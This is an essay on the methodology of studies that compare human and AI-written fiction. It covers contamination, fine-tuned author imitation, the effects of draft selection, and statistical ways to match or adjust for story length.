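| Human and ChatGPT-4 together | 145.0 |
| Original author | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, detailed prompt | 134.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, opening only | 130.7 |

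The whole range is 14.3 points over 25 stories, or roughly a fifth of a place per story, and only the difference between the top and bottom rows was clearly larger than chance. Readers disagreed most about the original authors, whom some ranked very high and others very low, and least about the collaborations. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI assistance makes quality more uniform without raising it much. They also report that readers found the collaborations the least original, but the participants ranked the texts only from best to worst. The remarks about originality come from two later discussion groups with seven people in total.

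A shared opening removes differences of subject, setting and characters, and it lets readers compare the endings directly. It also spares the model some of the hardest parts of writing a story. The model doesn't have to find a voice, because a person has already written a page in one, and a weakness at beginning stories can't affect the result. This may partly explain the small differences in the table. The task also isn't quite the same for the model and the novelists. The researchers cut the openings from novels, sometimes from near the start, so the "original ending" was often just the next page of a long book, while ChatGPT-4 was told to write the second half of a story. Asano and Bastos note that some original continuations seemed to skip parts of the plot, and that this may have lowered their rankings.

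One of the fiction writers was also on the research team, which prompted ChatGPT-4 and worked on the collaborations. A researcher who has written the human ending and then prompts a model to write a competing one may find it difficult to put equal effort into both.

### Texts that the model or the reader already knows

A model may have seen the human text in training, which researchers call contamination. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams raised this problem about the New Yorker stories, which were online. The newest story dates from May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so at least that one was probably new to the model. If a model had seen an older story, it could borrow details from the original while writing to the same plot, and readers would give it credit for them.

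An experiment that gives people and models the same opening to continue can end up testing a model's memory if the model has memorised the source. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, and found that memorisation varied enormously by book and by model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised one Harry Potter novel so completely that the researchers extracted a near-perfect copy by supplying the first few words of chapter one. The risk is much lower with an obscure novel, but developers have trained models on Books3, which is also where the *StoryScope* researchers got their human stories.

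To avoid testing a model on texts from its training data, researchers can use human texts that are newer than the model, or invent a task as odd as the pterodactyl story. This only works until the material is published. Chakrabarty and colleagues published their 12 plots and more than 2,000 expert verdicts with written reasons, and Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams put all 65 of their stories online. Models trained since then may have been trained on both the task and detailed criticism of earlier answers. If a 2026 model is given the same 12 plots, as people can do with a benchmark like *CreativityPrism*, some of its improvement will probably come from this exposure.

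It is harder to prevent readers from recognising famous authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked beforehand that their experts didn't know the stories in their group, and told them not to use search engines. But a professor of creative writing might still recognise Murakami's manner in a story they had never read. LLM judges may be even more likely to recognise an author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether current models could tell from one text whether a person or an AI had written it, and in some tests which person or which AI. One story combined AI ideas with human prose, and the model correctly identified the source of each, citing the stock moral at the end for the ideas and some ungrammatical phrases for the prose.

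The human stories can be contaminated too, if people use a model to write them. Chakrabarty and colleagues decided against collecting amateur stories partly because another team had estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used language models for such tasks. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which took its human stories from Reddit, warns that a few may be partly or wholly AI-written, and used two AI detectors to look for them. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams could tell their five volunteers not to use a model, but researchers can't do that for thousands of anonymous stories already online.

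## Which writers and which models should be compared?

Researchers have to choose who will write the human texts, which models to compare with them, and how to use those models. How they use a model can by itself reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), expert readers mostly preferred trained writers' work to GPT-4o's when the model worked from a long prompt. The same experts mostly preferred GPT-4o's work after the model was fine-tuned on the books of the author it was imitating.

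### One brief for everyone

Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also led the New Yorker study, and two co-authors recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of MFA programmes, the American graduate degrees in creative writing. The researchers and five doctoral students in English literature chose 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King and Sally Rooney, and one passage by each. Their brief for each author contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of the chosen passage. The writers had to produce a passage of up to 450 words with that content in that style. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same brief.

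For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books and had that copy write one more passage.

Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing which was which. For quality, they picked the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the real author's passage and picked the closer imitation. The 28 writers served as the expert readers, though nobody judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from a crowd-work site served as the lay readers. Experts made 1,440 of the 10,920 choices. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

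| AI passage by | Experts, quality | Lay readers, quality | Experts, style | Lay readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

A researcher who had tested only prompted GPT-4o on experts would have reported that it falls far short of trained writers. One who had tested only the fine-tuned version would have reported that it beats them. Lay readers would have preferred GPT-4o's prose in either experiment, and fine-tuning mainly made it a much better mimic in their eyes. (The researchers report these results as odds ratios, the largest of which is 16.65. That sounds more lopsided than four choices in five, but it describes the same judgments.)

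The 30 living authors might be easier to imitate than the full 50, so Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the prompted and fine-tuned results for each author separately. For the median author, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. The choice of authors therefore can't explain the reversal.

### How the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o

The training had six steps.

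1. They bought e-books of the author's works (two books for Tony Tulathimutte, 22 for Haruki Murakami) and converted them to plain text.
2. They cut the text into passages of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own.
3. They had GPT-4o describe each passage: what happens, who is in it, and whether the narration is in the first or third person.
4. They turned each passage into a training example. The instruction asked for a passage of a given length, in the author's style, with the content in the description. The correct answer was the passage that the author had really written.
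5. They ran these examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to the correct answers. For most authors, the model went through the whole set three times.
6. They gave the fine-tuned model the description of a passage that they had kept out of the training set, which was the one the human writers had also worked from.

Engineers call this method instruction back-translation because it starts from an answer and works backwards to a question that could have prompted it. It is useful here because nobody has to write new prose to train the model.

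Fine-tuning also had the model practise the exact exercise on which readers would judge it, repeatedly, with the right answer supplied each time. The human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered of the author's books. Fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as prompting on average, according to the companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon. So the fine-tuned model had far more information than the writers, as well as a different kind of training. This matters to anyone who wants to conclude that the model is a more talented mimic, though it may not matter to a publisher who wants to know what the technology can do.

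The researchers also generated a new fine-tuned passage whenever the model had copied the original or left out some of the content, though both problems were rare. They then had ordinary GPT-4o fix grammar, typos, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies. They describe no such clean-up for the human passages, one of which still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". I doubt that this decided the result, since experts praised the fine-tuned passages for their voice, and ordinary GPT-4o had lost badly when it wrote the passages itself. A stricter comparison would have copy-edited both sides or neither.

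### Clichés, and what else the experts disliked

To find out why fine-tuning helped, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the cliché density of each passage, the percentage of its words that belong to clichés. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list every cliché it could find. Because models tend to list too many, two of the researchers separately marked the ones they considered real clichés, and the team counted only those that both had marked.

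They also ran the passages through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but 3 per cent (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. When experts compared the prompted passages with human ones, they tended to reject those Pangram flagged. Cliché density accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between being flagged and being rejected. After fine-tuning, it accounted for about 1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

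The researchers also report a correlation of 0.60 between cliché density and Pangram's score, but they pooled human and AI passages, which causes the same problem as in the 2024 study of five-sentence stories. Pangram scores nearly all human passages close to 0 and nearly all prompted ones close to 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the prompted models using more clichés than the writers did. It isn't evidence that a human passage with more clichés looks more like AI.

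Sixteen per cent also leaves most of the experts' dislike unexplained, and their written comments suggest other causes. In the scene from Tulathimutte, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email and gets a mild response. Prompted GPT-4o compared the email's subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, then explained the anticlimax in its last sentence. Experts objected to both the comparisons and the explanation. The fine-tuned model called the replies "a turbocharged Like button", and one expert praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice". Paramveer Dhillon, one of the co-authors, said in an interview with the University of Michigan, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), that experts were especially sensitive to over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and "a smoothness that did not feel earned".

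Developers may have trained some of these habits into the models. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, argue that fiction often depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, which developers explicitly train assistants to avoid. If they are right, a prompt has to work against that training, while fine-tuning on novels can partly undo it.

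### Why one paper says 83 per cent and the other 73

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human passages on quality 82.7 per cent of the time in the prompted condition. In the table above, experts chose the AI passage 19, 43 and 19 per cent of the time, an average of 27, so they chose the human one only 73 per cent of the time. The figures differ even though the papers describe the same 28 experts and 150 pairs.

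The results differ because the two papers count the experts' choices differently. Three experts judged each pair. Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted a pair as a human win if at least two of the three chose the human passage, and by that method the human passages won about 124 of the 150 pairs, or 83 per cent. The larger paper counts every expert's choice separately, and by that method the human passages received about 327 of the 450 choices, or 73 per cent.

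Majority voting usually makes a lead look larger, because a two-to-one win counts as much as a unanimous one. If both papers used the same expert judgments, as seems likely from the numbers, at least 45 of the 124 human wins were by two to one. The 62 per cent that Chakrabarty and Dhillon report for the fine-tuned model is also a share of votes, and corresponds to 58 per cent of individual choices. Both methods are valid, but individual choices measure how likely an expert is to prefer the human passage, while votes measure how often a panel of three would. Comparing votes from one paper with individual choices from another could therefore show a difference of ten points where there is none.

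### How far the result reaches

The expert readers had also written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they judged the work of peers with similar training, mostly aged 25 to 35. One told the researchers that an MFA "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way". If MFA programmes teach a shared taste, it would have raised the scores of the human passages. That would make the experts' preference for human writing over the prompted models' writing a little less impressive, and their preference for the fine-tuned model more so.

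The 90 pairs in the fine-tuned condition contain only 30 AI passages, each paired with all three human passages for its author. One superb AI passage could therefore win up to three pairs. The researchers adjusted their margins of error for each reader judging many pairs, but not for the reuse of passages, so the true margins are probably wider than the published ones. This hardly affects the style results, where the AI won by a lot. On quality, though, the experts' 58 per cent preference for AI has a published range of 52 to 64 per cent, and a modest widening could extend that range to include an even split.

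The reuse matters even more for individual authors, because each author's result depends on a single AI passage. The fine-tuned model won on style for 29 of the 30 authors and lost only on Tulathimutte, where readers chose it 18 per cent of the time. Speaking to the University of Michigan, Dhillon suggested that Tulathimutte had written too few books to train on, and that his transgressive humour and internet slang are hard to reproduce. The paper gives little support to the first explanation, since the amount of training text had no detectable relationship with success across the 30 authors. The humour may well be the reason, but it may equally be that the model happened to produce a weak passage. A second passage from the same model would have helped to tell.

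The passages were also short, and the brief specified what happens in them, so nobody had to invent a plot or keep a character consistent for 300 pages. Dhillon was fairly confident that the imitation of style would carry over to longer work, but thought coherence across a whole book was the bigger challenge. Zierstek and colleagues, who work for the company Pageshift Entertainment, have tried to extend fine-tuning to whole books. They summarise a human-written book at several levels of detail, then train a model to work in the opposite direction, from a prompt to a plan, to more detailed plans, to the book itself. They report that this moves the prose away from the style of an AI assistant and towards that of human fiction, but this does not show that readers would prefer the resulting novels.

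Several of the authors, such as Han Kang and Yoko Ogawa, don't write in English, so anyone imitating them was partly imitating a translator.

### Amateurs, graduates or prizewinners

The human writers in a comparison can be almost anyone, from the amateurs on the online forum that Tutone and colleagues used to an established novelist like Pron. MFA students fall in between, and I think they are a sensible choice for many purposes because they are skilled, numerous enough to recruit and easy to identify. Each study still needs to define "expert". The title of the 2025 paper refers to "Expert Human Writers", which could be misread as meaning the famous authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon never asked readers to choose between Murakami and an AI imitation of him, because some readers would know the original or could find it online.

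The number of writers matters, as well as their standing. An experiment with one novelist can show that he beats a model, but he may be unusually good at film synopses. With 28 writers, a researcher can learn something about a group, though only about those willing to take part. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had trouble finding more because many writers wouldn't work with AI researchers. We don't know whether those who refused would have written better.

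Writers can also be good at something other than the task. The MFA writers could choose which authors to imitate, which probably helped them, while the models had to imitate all 50. But the researchers note that MFA students may not be especially good mimics, because they are taught to find their own voice. The fine-tuned model won at imitation, and the result could have been different if the writers had used their own voices, though it's not clear what the model would have been fine-tuned on in that case.

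### Pay, time and revision

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $75 per passage and told them to take as long as they needed to do their best work. These terms are generous for this kind of research and much better than those on crowd-work sites, where people earn more by finishing quickly. But they still don't reproduce the conditions in which good fiction usually gets written. One writer said afterwards that the work had felt "on some level" like labour for pay, and the researchers concede that money may not bring out the best in people who normally write for its own sake.

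Equal conditions are hard to define. A model takes seconds to write a passage, so an equal time limit would be unreasonable for one side or the other. Equal budgets would also be lopsided, because the researchers estimate that generating 100,000 words costs $3, and at that rate the $75 paid for one human passage would buy more than 5,000 AI passages of the same length. They also estimate that fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words costs about $81 for the median author, compared with $25,000 for a writer. But they note that this covers only raw text, which someone would still have to steer and edit into a book.

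Researchers can report the conditions and consider which side they favour. Human writers revise as they go, unlike a model that produces one passage and stops. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote a writer who said after the experiment that the AI could be "super polished on the first attempt", while the writer's own process was slow and full of revision. Researchers could give the model the same opportunity to revise by asking it to criticise and rewrite its draft. A disappointing result from a single draft is weak evidence of how the model would do with three.

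### One model or many

Averages across models can hide differences between them. In the prompted condition, the planned analysis combined all three models and showed that experts strongly preferred the passages by trained human writers. That preference was clear for GPT-4o and Gemini. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, experts chose the AI passage 43 per cent of the time on quality, with a margin of error from 33 to 54 per cent, so their slight preference for the human writers could be chance.

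If a study tests only one model, the faults it finds may be specific to that model. Which models to test depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out whether any current model can match a group of writers, it makes sense to test the strongest few and report each separately. To describe what readers are likely to see online, it makes more sense to test the models people use, in proportion to their use, probably using prompts written with fairly little effort.

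Testing every model under every set-up can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the set-up. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) did this without human writers. It tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all 160 tasks under each of two ways of delivering the instructions. If one way works better for all six, the advantage probably comes from the method. The 2025 experiment couldn't do this for fine-tuning, because GPT-4o was the only one of its three models that outsiders could fine-tune through the developer's service at the time. We therefore can't tell whether Claude, which did better with experts before any fine-tuning, would have gained as much.

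### The best of several drafts

Because a model writes a different text each time, researchers must also decide how many drafts to generate and which to use. These choices can matter as much as the choice of model.

Suppose a model and a person write equally well, and the quality of their texts varies in the same way, so that readers split evenly between one text from each. If a researcher generates five drafts and enters the one readers would like best against a single human text, the model's entry wins five times out of six, or 83 per cent of the time, because each of the six texts is equally likely to be the best and five of them are the model's. The win rate rises with the number of drafts even though the model is unchanged. With n drafts the model's entry wins n times out of n + 1, which is 67 per cent for two drafts and 95 per cent for twenty.

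Those figures assume that whoever picks the draft knows exactly what readers like. Picking at random gives no advantage, and most real selection falls somewhere in between. A researcher could use an LLM judge to choose, but Tutone and colleagues found that such judges are not a reliable proxy for human readers. If a judge agreed with readers about which of two drafts was better 60 per cent of the time, entering the draft it preferred would raise the model's share of wins from 50 to only about 53 per cent. An experienced editor would presumably do better.

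Picking the best of several drafts is acceptable if the researchers say they did it. People who use models for fiction generate several versions and keep the one they like, and human writers throw away drafts too. But the comparison is unfair if only one side gets to choose. Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced a draft only if it copied the original or left out required content, and never because it was dull, which seems reasonable to me. Ideally, researchers would set such a rule before generating anything and report how many drafts they discarded.

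### Old models in new papers

The GPT-4o in these experiments was the version of 6 August 2024, and the Claude and Gemini models also date from 2024. The researchers registered the current version of their plan in July 2025, released the paper that October and revised it in November 2026, when that version of GPT-4o was more than two years old. The revised paper has 516 lay readers, up from 131 in the companion paper presented at a conference in April 2026, but it uses the same passages. By September 2026, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* was using Claude Sonnet 5 and versions of GPT-5.6 only to mark its stories.

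Delays like this are hard to avoid because careful human writers need weeks or months, expert readers need more time, and peer review follows. Researchers usually generate the model's texts near the start, though this takes only minutes. They could instead generate them after collecting the human texts, which would at least remove the writing time from the delay.

If an old model beat human writers, its successors probably would too, but an old model's loss is weak evidence about its successors. The preference experts showed in 2024 for human writing over prompted models may therefore no longer hold. If a fine-tuned GPT-4o could already imitate living novelists better than MFA writers did, I would expect a fine-tuned current model to do so too. This isn't guaranteed, because developers don't train mainly for fiction, and progress on coding tests doesn't necessarily make a model's stories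 better. Zierstek and colleagues argue that models optimised to follow instructions and carry out tasks remain poorly suited to high-quality creative writing.

Studies of how a model is set up can also be mistaken for evidence that newer models write better. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with professional writers, cites the fine-tuning experiment to support its statement that new models appear to be getting better at creative writing. But that experiment compared the same model used in two ways, so its gain can't come from a newer release. To measure progress between releases, researchers need to give successive models the same briefs and the same kind of prompt, then show the results to the same readers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) covers three years of models, but it examines whether they are growing alike, not whether they are catching up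 with people.

Comparisons from 2026 fill the gap only partly. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. Lay readers in their own study also preferred prompted models, but people who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI are not a random sample. Two later reports have headlines about recognising AI writing. In August, dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) covered research from Cambridge University Press, and in December, Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) covered another study in which people did poorly at telling the two apart. The trained writers in the experiments so far have competed mainly against models from 2023 and 2024, so the most useful next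 experiment would be to repeat the MFA contest with current models, both prompted and fine-tuned.

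## How is length matched, and what goes wrong?

When people and a model work from the same brief, one side may still write twice as much as the other, and the extra words can change the scores even if the writing is no better.

A longer story has more room for description and dialogue, so readers may find it richer. In the blind ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected, model stories scored clearly higher than human ones on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. For elaboration, or detail, model stories averaged 3.54 out of 5 and human stories 3.17. The researchers note that elaboration is closely related to length, so some of that lead may be due to longer stories. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Spoiler Alert* that LLM judges also tend to give longer texts higher scores.

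Text metrics also change with length. Sui and colleagues plot how predictable a story's ending is after each sentence and calculate, among other statistics, the share of points where the curve turns sharply. They rescaled every curve to the same width and height to make short and long stories comparable. The statistic still had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of points on the curve, because a denser curve has more sharp corners. They advise interpreting it alongside story length.

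Researchers can limit length before anyone writes, or they can drop, cut, sort or adjust the texts afterwards.

### Caps and word targets

The simplest limit is a cap, such as the 450 words allowed in the contest between MFA writers and AI imitators. Texts under a cap can still differ widely in length, because one writer can stop at 150 words while another uses all 450. A cap on the number of sentences also doesn't limit the number of words. In the 2024 study of five-sentence stories, the models wrote longer sentences than the human writers did.

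A model given the same request many times tends to write about the same amount each time. To prevent this, Tutone and colleagues told their models to write between 200 and 500 words and to vary the length, giving 235, 435 and 323 as examples. They describe no such limit for the human stories, which they sampled at random from a Reddit forum, so the length of those stories was up to the forum's users.

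*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead based the model's limits on how much people had written. Participants and GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, wrote short stories in stages. The researchers asked the model for 100 to 200 words at each stage, with a hard cap of 250 words for a draft and 300 for a revision. This is a better match, but it relies on the model keeping to the range.

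Models are often bad at matching a requested length. In *StoryScope*, five recent models wrote stories from premises taken from 10,272 published human stories. Each prompt asked for "approximately" a stated number of words. These targets averaged 6,242 words, and the human stories averaged 6,403.

| Model | Average words | Average miss, as a share of the target | Stories within 10% of the target |
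|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 17% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 40% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 35% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 37% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 40% | 12.8% |

Three of the models wrote about half of what the prompts asked for. GPT-5.4 overshot by only 409 words on average, but it had the smallest share of stories near the target. Its errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. For example, a model that writes 6,500 words for both a 3,000-word target and a 10,000-word target gets the average exactly right, although the first story is more than twice as long as it should be and the second is about a third too short. GPT-5.4 may have done something like this, because its average and median lengths were almost the same (6,651 and 6,515 words), while the human stories varied a lot and had a median of only 5,035. Similar average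 lengths in two groups therefore don't show that the individual stories were matched.

Length is hard to match partly because people can usually see how much they have written, while a model that simply produces text has to estimate. Li and colleagues showed their participants a live word count. Researchers could check each story with a program and ask the model to try again if it misses the range. They would then need to report how many attempts they discarded, as with any other selection of drafts.

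### Dropping texts or cutting them short

Researchers who already have the texts can drop those that are unusually long or short. Sui and colleagues did this when they compared an LLM judge's scores for *New Yorker* stories, amateur stories and model stories. They kept human stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words, which left 53 of their 261 *New Yorker* stories. All 261 averaged 3,365 words, so the remaining stories were shorter than usual for the magazine.

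The band fit the models' stories even less well. Sui and colleagues had 320 stories by ten leading models, written for EQ-Bench, a public benchmark for creative writing. The median length was 1,102 words, and only 14 per cent of the stories fell in the band, about half of them by one model, GPT-5.2. The researchers therefore reported separate results for GPT-5.2's stories within the band and for all ten models' stories at every length. The judge scored the first group 84.3 out of 100 and the second 81.9, against 78.6 for *The New Yorker*, so the choice of group made little difference here. Sui and colleagues took the models' higher scores as evidence that the judge was missing something. In general, though, a narrower band matches lengths more closely but may leave texts that are less typical of either side.

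Truncation keeps every story in the comparison but cuts them all at the same point. EQ-Bench cuts stories at 4,000 characters, or about 700 English words, before judging them. That would keep nearly two-thirds of a 1,102-word model story but only about a fifth of a 3,365-word *New Yorker* story. Both would lose their endings, and the longer story would also lose most of what its opening set up.

Cutting texts to the same length does less harm when readers are judging sentences rather than plots, or when everyone knows the texts are extracts. In one of their experiments, Sui and colleagues cut some passages at 2,000 words and warned readers that these might end abruptly. Without a warning, a reader could easily blame the writer for the missing ending.

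### Comparing stories of similar length

Researchers can also keep every text whole and compare stories of similar length. *StoryScope* needed such a check because it trained a program to tell human stories from AI ones using 257 features of plot, character, setting and so on. The human stories were longer, so the program might have been detecting length instead.

They scored the program with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies human stories and how well it identifies AI stories. A perfect score is 100. There were five AI stories for every human one, so labeling every story as AI would score about 45. The program scored 93.2. A second program that saw only word counts scored 55.9, so length helped tell human and AI stories apart, but not much.

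The researchers then divided the human test stories into ten bands of length and drew equal numbers of AI stories from the same bands, which gave them 1,377 stories on each side, with medians of 4,973 and 4,951 words. The first program still scored 93.2. It also did about equally well on short, medium and long stories (91.6, 94.3 and 93.7), so it wasn't relying on length to identify the AI stories.

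Matching length in this way also changed the mix of models. Three of the five models averaged around 3,000 words, so most of the AI stories in the longest bands must be by the other two, Claude and GPT-5.4. If those two had also been the best writers, the human stories would have faced stronger competition in the longest band than across all lengths.

Sui and colleagues also divided their stories into four bands by word count, and their results show how few stories can be left to compare. Their measure of unpredictability is the share of a forecasting model's 100 guesses about the ending that are wrong, averaged over the story. Overall, it was 0.765 for stories from *The New Yorker* and 0.630 for stories by the ten models. The results for each band follow, with the number of stories in brackets.

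| Words | *New Yorker* | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 94–1,070 | 0.587 (6) | 0.636 (151) |
| 1,070–1,789 | 0.706 (26) | 0.633 (107) |
| 1,789–3,125 | 0.759 (69) | 0.618 (57) |
| 3,125–4,977 | 0.784 (160) | 0.534 (5) |

Only the third band has plenty of stories from both sides. The gap there is 0.14, about the same as overall, which is good evidence that length doesn't explain the gap. The models do better in the shortest band, but that band has only six *New Yorker* stories, and the longest band has only five model stories.

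### Adjusting the scores

The last option is to leave the texts alone and remove the effect of length from the scores. Li and colleagues first tested whether this was necessary, and found a correlation of 0.178 between creativity ratings and word count across their 427 stories. The correlation was very unlikely to be chance, but it was weak, as differences in length would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. They then residualised the ratings on word count, which means they fitted the line that best predicts a story's rating from its length and replaced each rating with its distance above or below that line. A story rated higher than expected for its length gets a positive number.

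The researchers fitted one line to the pooled sample, which included stories written by people, by AI, and by people and AI together.

| Story | Written by | Words | Rating | Rating predicted from length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person | 100 | 3.0 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| B | Person | 200 | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| C | Person | 300 | 3.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| D | Model | 300 | 4.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
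| E | Model | 400 | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| F | Model | 500 | 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

The model stories have an average rating of 4.6 and the human stories 3.2, a gap of 1.4 points. Within each group, ratings rise by 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. The model stories are 200 words longer on average, so length explains 0.4 points of the gap and the other 1.0 is a real difference. Stories C and D, which are both 300 words long, also differ by 1.0 points.

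The pooled line, however, rises by 0.5 points per 100 words because it mixes the gap between the groups with the effect of length, as in the earlier pooled example. After the adjustment, the human stories average −0.2 and the model stories +0.2. The resulting gap of 0.4 is far too small, although the unadjusted gap was too large.

If length has the same effect in both groups, there is a simple rule for how much of the gap survives:

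adjusted gap = real gap × (1 − share of the variation in length that lies between the groups)

Variation here means squared distance from the overall average of 300 words, which adds up to 100,000 across all the stories. If every story had its own group's average length, 200 or 400 words, the total would be 60,000. The share is therefore 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.6, and the adjusted gap is 1.0 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4. When the two groups have the same average length, the share is zero and the adjustment leaves the gap unchanged. The adjustment distorts the gap most when the average lengths differ most, which is when researchers are most likely to want it.

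Under this rule, a pooled adjustment can shrink a real difference but can't create one. Li and colleagues found that readers rated all-AI stories as more creative than all-human ones, so the adjustment would have reduced that difference, though probably not by much, because the researchers also based the model's word limits on what people wrote.

The remedy, as in the comparison of pupils' essays with GPT-5's, is to tell the regression who wrote each story:

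rating = β₀ + β₁ × words + β₂ × author + error

For the six invented stories, with "author" again 0 for a person and 1 for a model, this correctly gives 0.002 points per word for β₁ and 1.0 for β₂. Sui and colleagues used this kind of regression on 781 stories, with a separate term for each collection. Each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of extra length added only about 0.02 to unpredictability. Adjusting for length in sentences reduced the gap between *The New Yorker* and the models from 0.135 to 0.115, and adjusting for length in words reduced it to 0.101. Length therefore explains between a seventh and a quarter of the gap. Adjusting for words also reduced one amateur collection's gap with *The New Yorker* from 0.072 to 0.038, and the remaining gap could have been chance.

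Even this regression assumes that length has the same effect in every group, which was not quite true here. Longer *New Yorker* stories tended to be less predictable, but the model stories showed no detectable link between length and predictability. The regression also produces an estimate whether or not the groups overlap in length. Its estimate for 4,000-word stories rests on many *New Yorker* stories and almost no model stories. The estimate doesn't show this imbalance, so it helps that Sui and colleagues also published the table of bands.

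Li and colleagues also tested whether length correlated with diversity, meaning how much the stories differ from one another. The correlation was almost zero (−0.004), and they made no adjustment for length. That is reasonable, but opposite trends in different groups can cancel out, so checking each group separately would have been safer.

### When length is part of the skill

Length is sometimes part of what the writer did well, but all these adjustments treat it as a nuisance. Suppose the evening class can write ghost stories of any length up to 1,000 words. One member writes 900 words because she has imagined a house, a family and a reason for the haunting. Another writes 200 because he ran out of ideas. If readers prefer her story, the extra length is one of the ways her better imagination improved it, and adjusting for length would take away some of the credit she deserves. Statisticians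 call a variable like this a mediator, because it lies on the path between the cause (the writer) and the effect (the rating).

In other cases, the extra words are padding, and the adjustment rightly removes their effect. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from word counts and ratings alone. A text can also be short for reasons that have little to do with skill. Li and colleagues gave their participants a soft limit of 15 minutes per stage and a hard limit of 20, so a slow typist would have written less.

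Whether to adjust for length depends on the question. An editor who wants to know which stories readers will like should use the stories as delivered. A researcher who wants to know whether a model writes better sentences should compare texts of equal length. Reporting both results takes little extra work, and a large difference between them is useful to know.

### Correcting the metric instead

For text metrics, researchers sometimes build the length correction into the formula. The best-known metric that needs one is the share of distinct words, a common measure of vocabulary variety. "The cat sat on the mat" has five distinct words out of six, a share of 0.83. The share tends to fall as a text gets longer because more of its words have already appeared. A writer might use 70 distinct words in the first 100 and 400 in the first 1,000, so the share would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 with no change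 in the writer's vocabulary. A model could therefore appear to have a richer vocabulary just by writing less.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by the number of distinct words one would expect in a text of that length. They called the result expectation-adjusted distinct. To work out the expected number, they imagined a writer who draws every word at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular word is (V − 1)/V. The chance that C draws all miss it is that fraction multiplied by itself C times. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of distinct words. With N distinct words in the actual text, the score is:

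adjusted score = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

With a vocabulary of 10,000, the correction does very little for the two texts above.

| | 100 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in the text | 70 | 400 |
| Plain share | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Expected distinct words | 99.5 | 951.7 |
| Adjusted score | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The formula wrongly assumes that all words are equally likely. In real English, "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty, while in the imaginary language it would turn up once in 10,000 words. A text this short drawn from that language would hardly ever repeat a word, so the expected number of different words is almost as high as the total number of words. A larger vocabulary weakens the correction further. With the 30,522 entries that Liu and colleagues used in their simulations, the longer text scores 0.41.

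The formula works better for its original purpose, scoring large sets of chatbot replies. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of length on sets of 2,000 sentences. If the sentences average ten words, the set has 20,000 words, and the expected number of distinct words is about 14,700. If the sentences are twice as long, the expected number is about 22,300, well short of double, so the correction has a real effect. But Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score still fell with length on text from Twitter, and they advised researchers to check for this before using the score.

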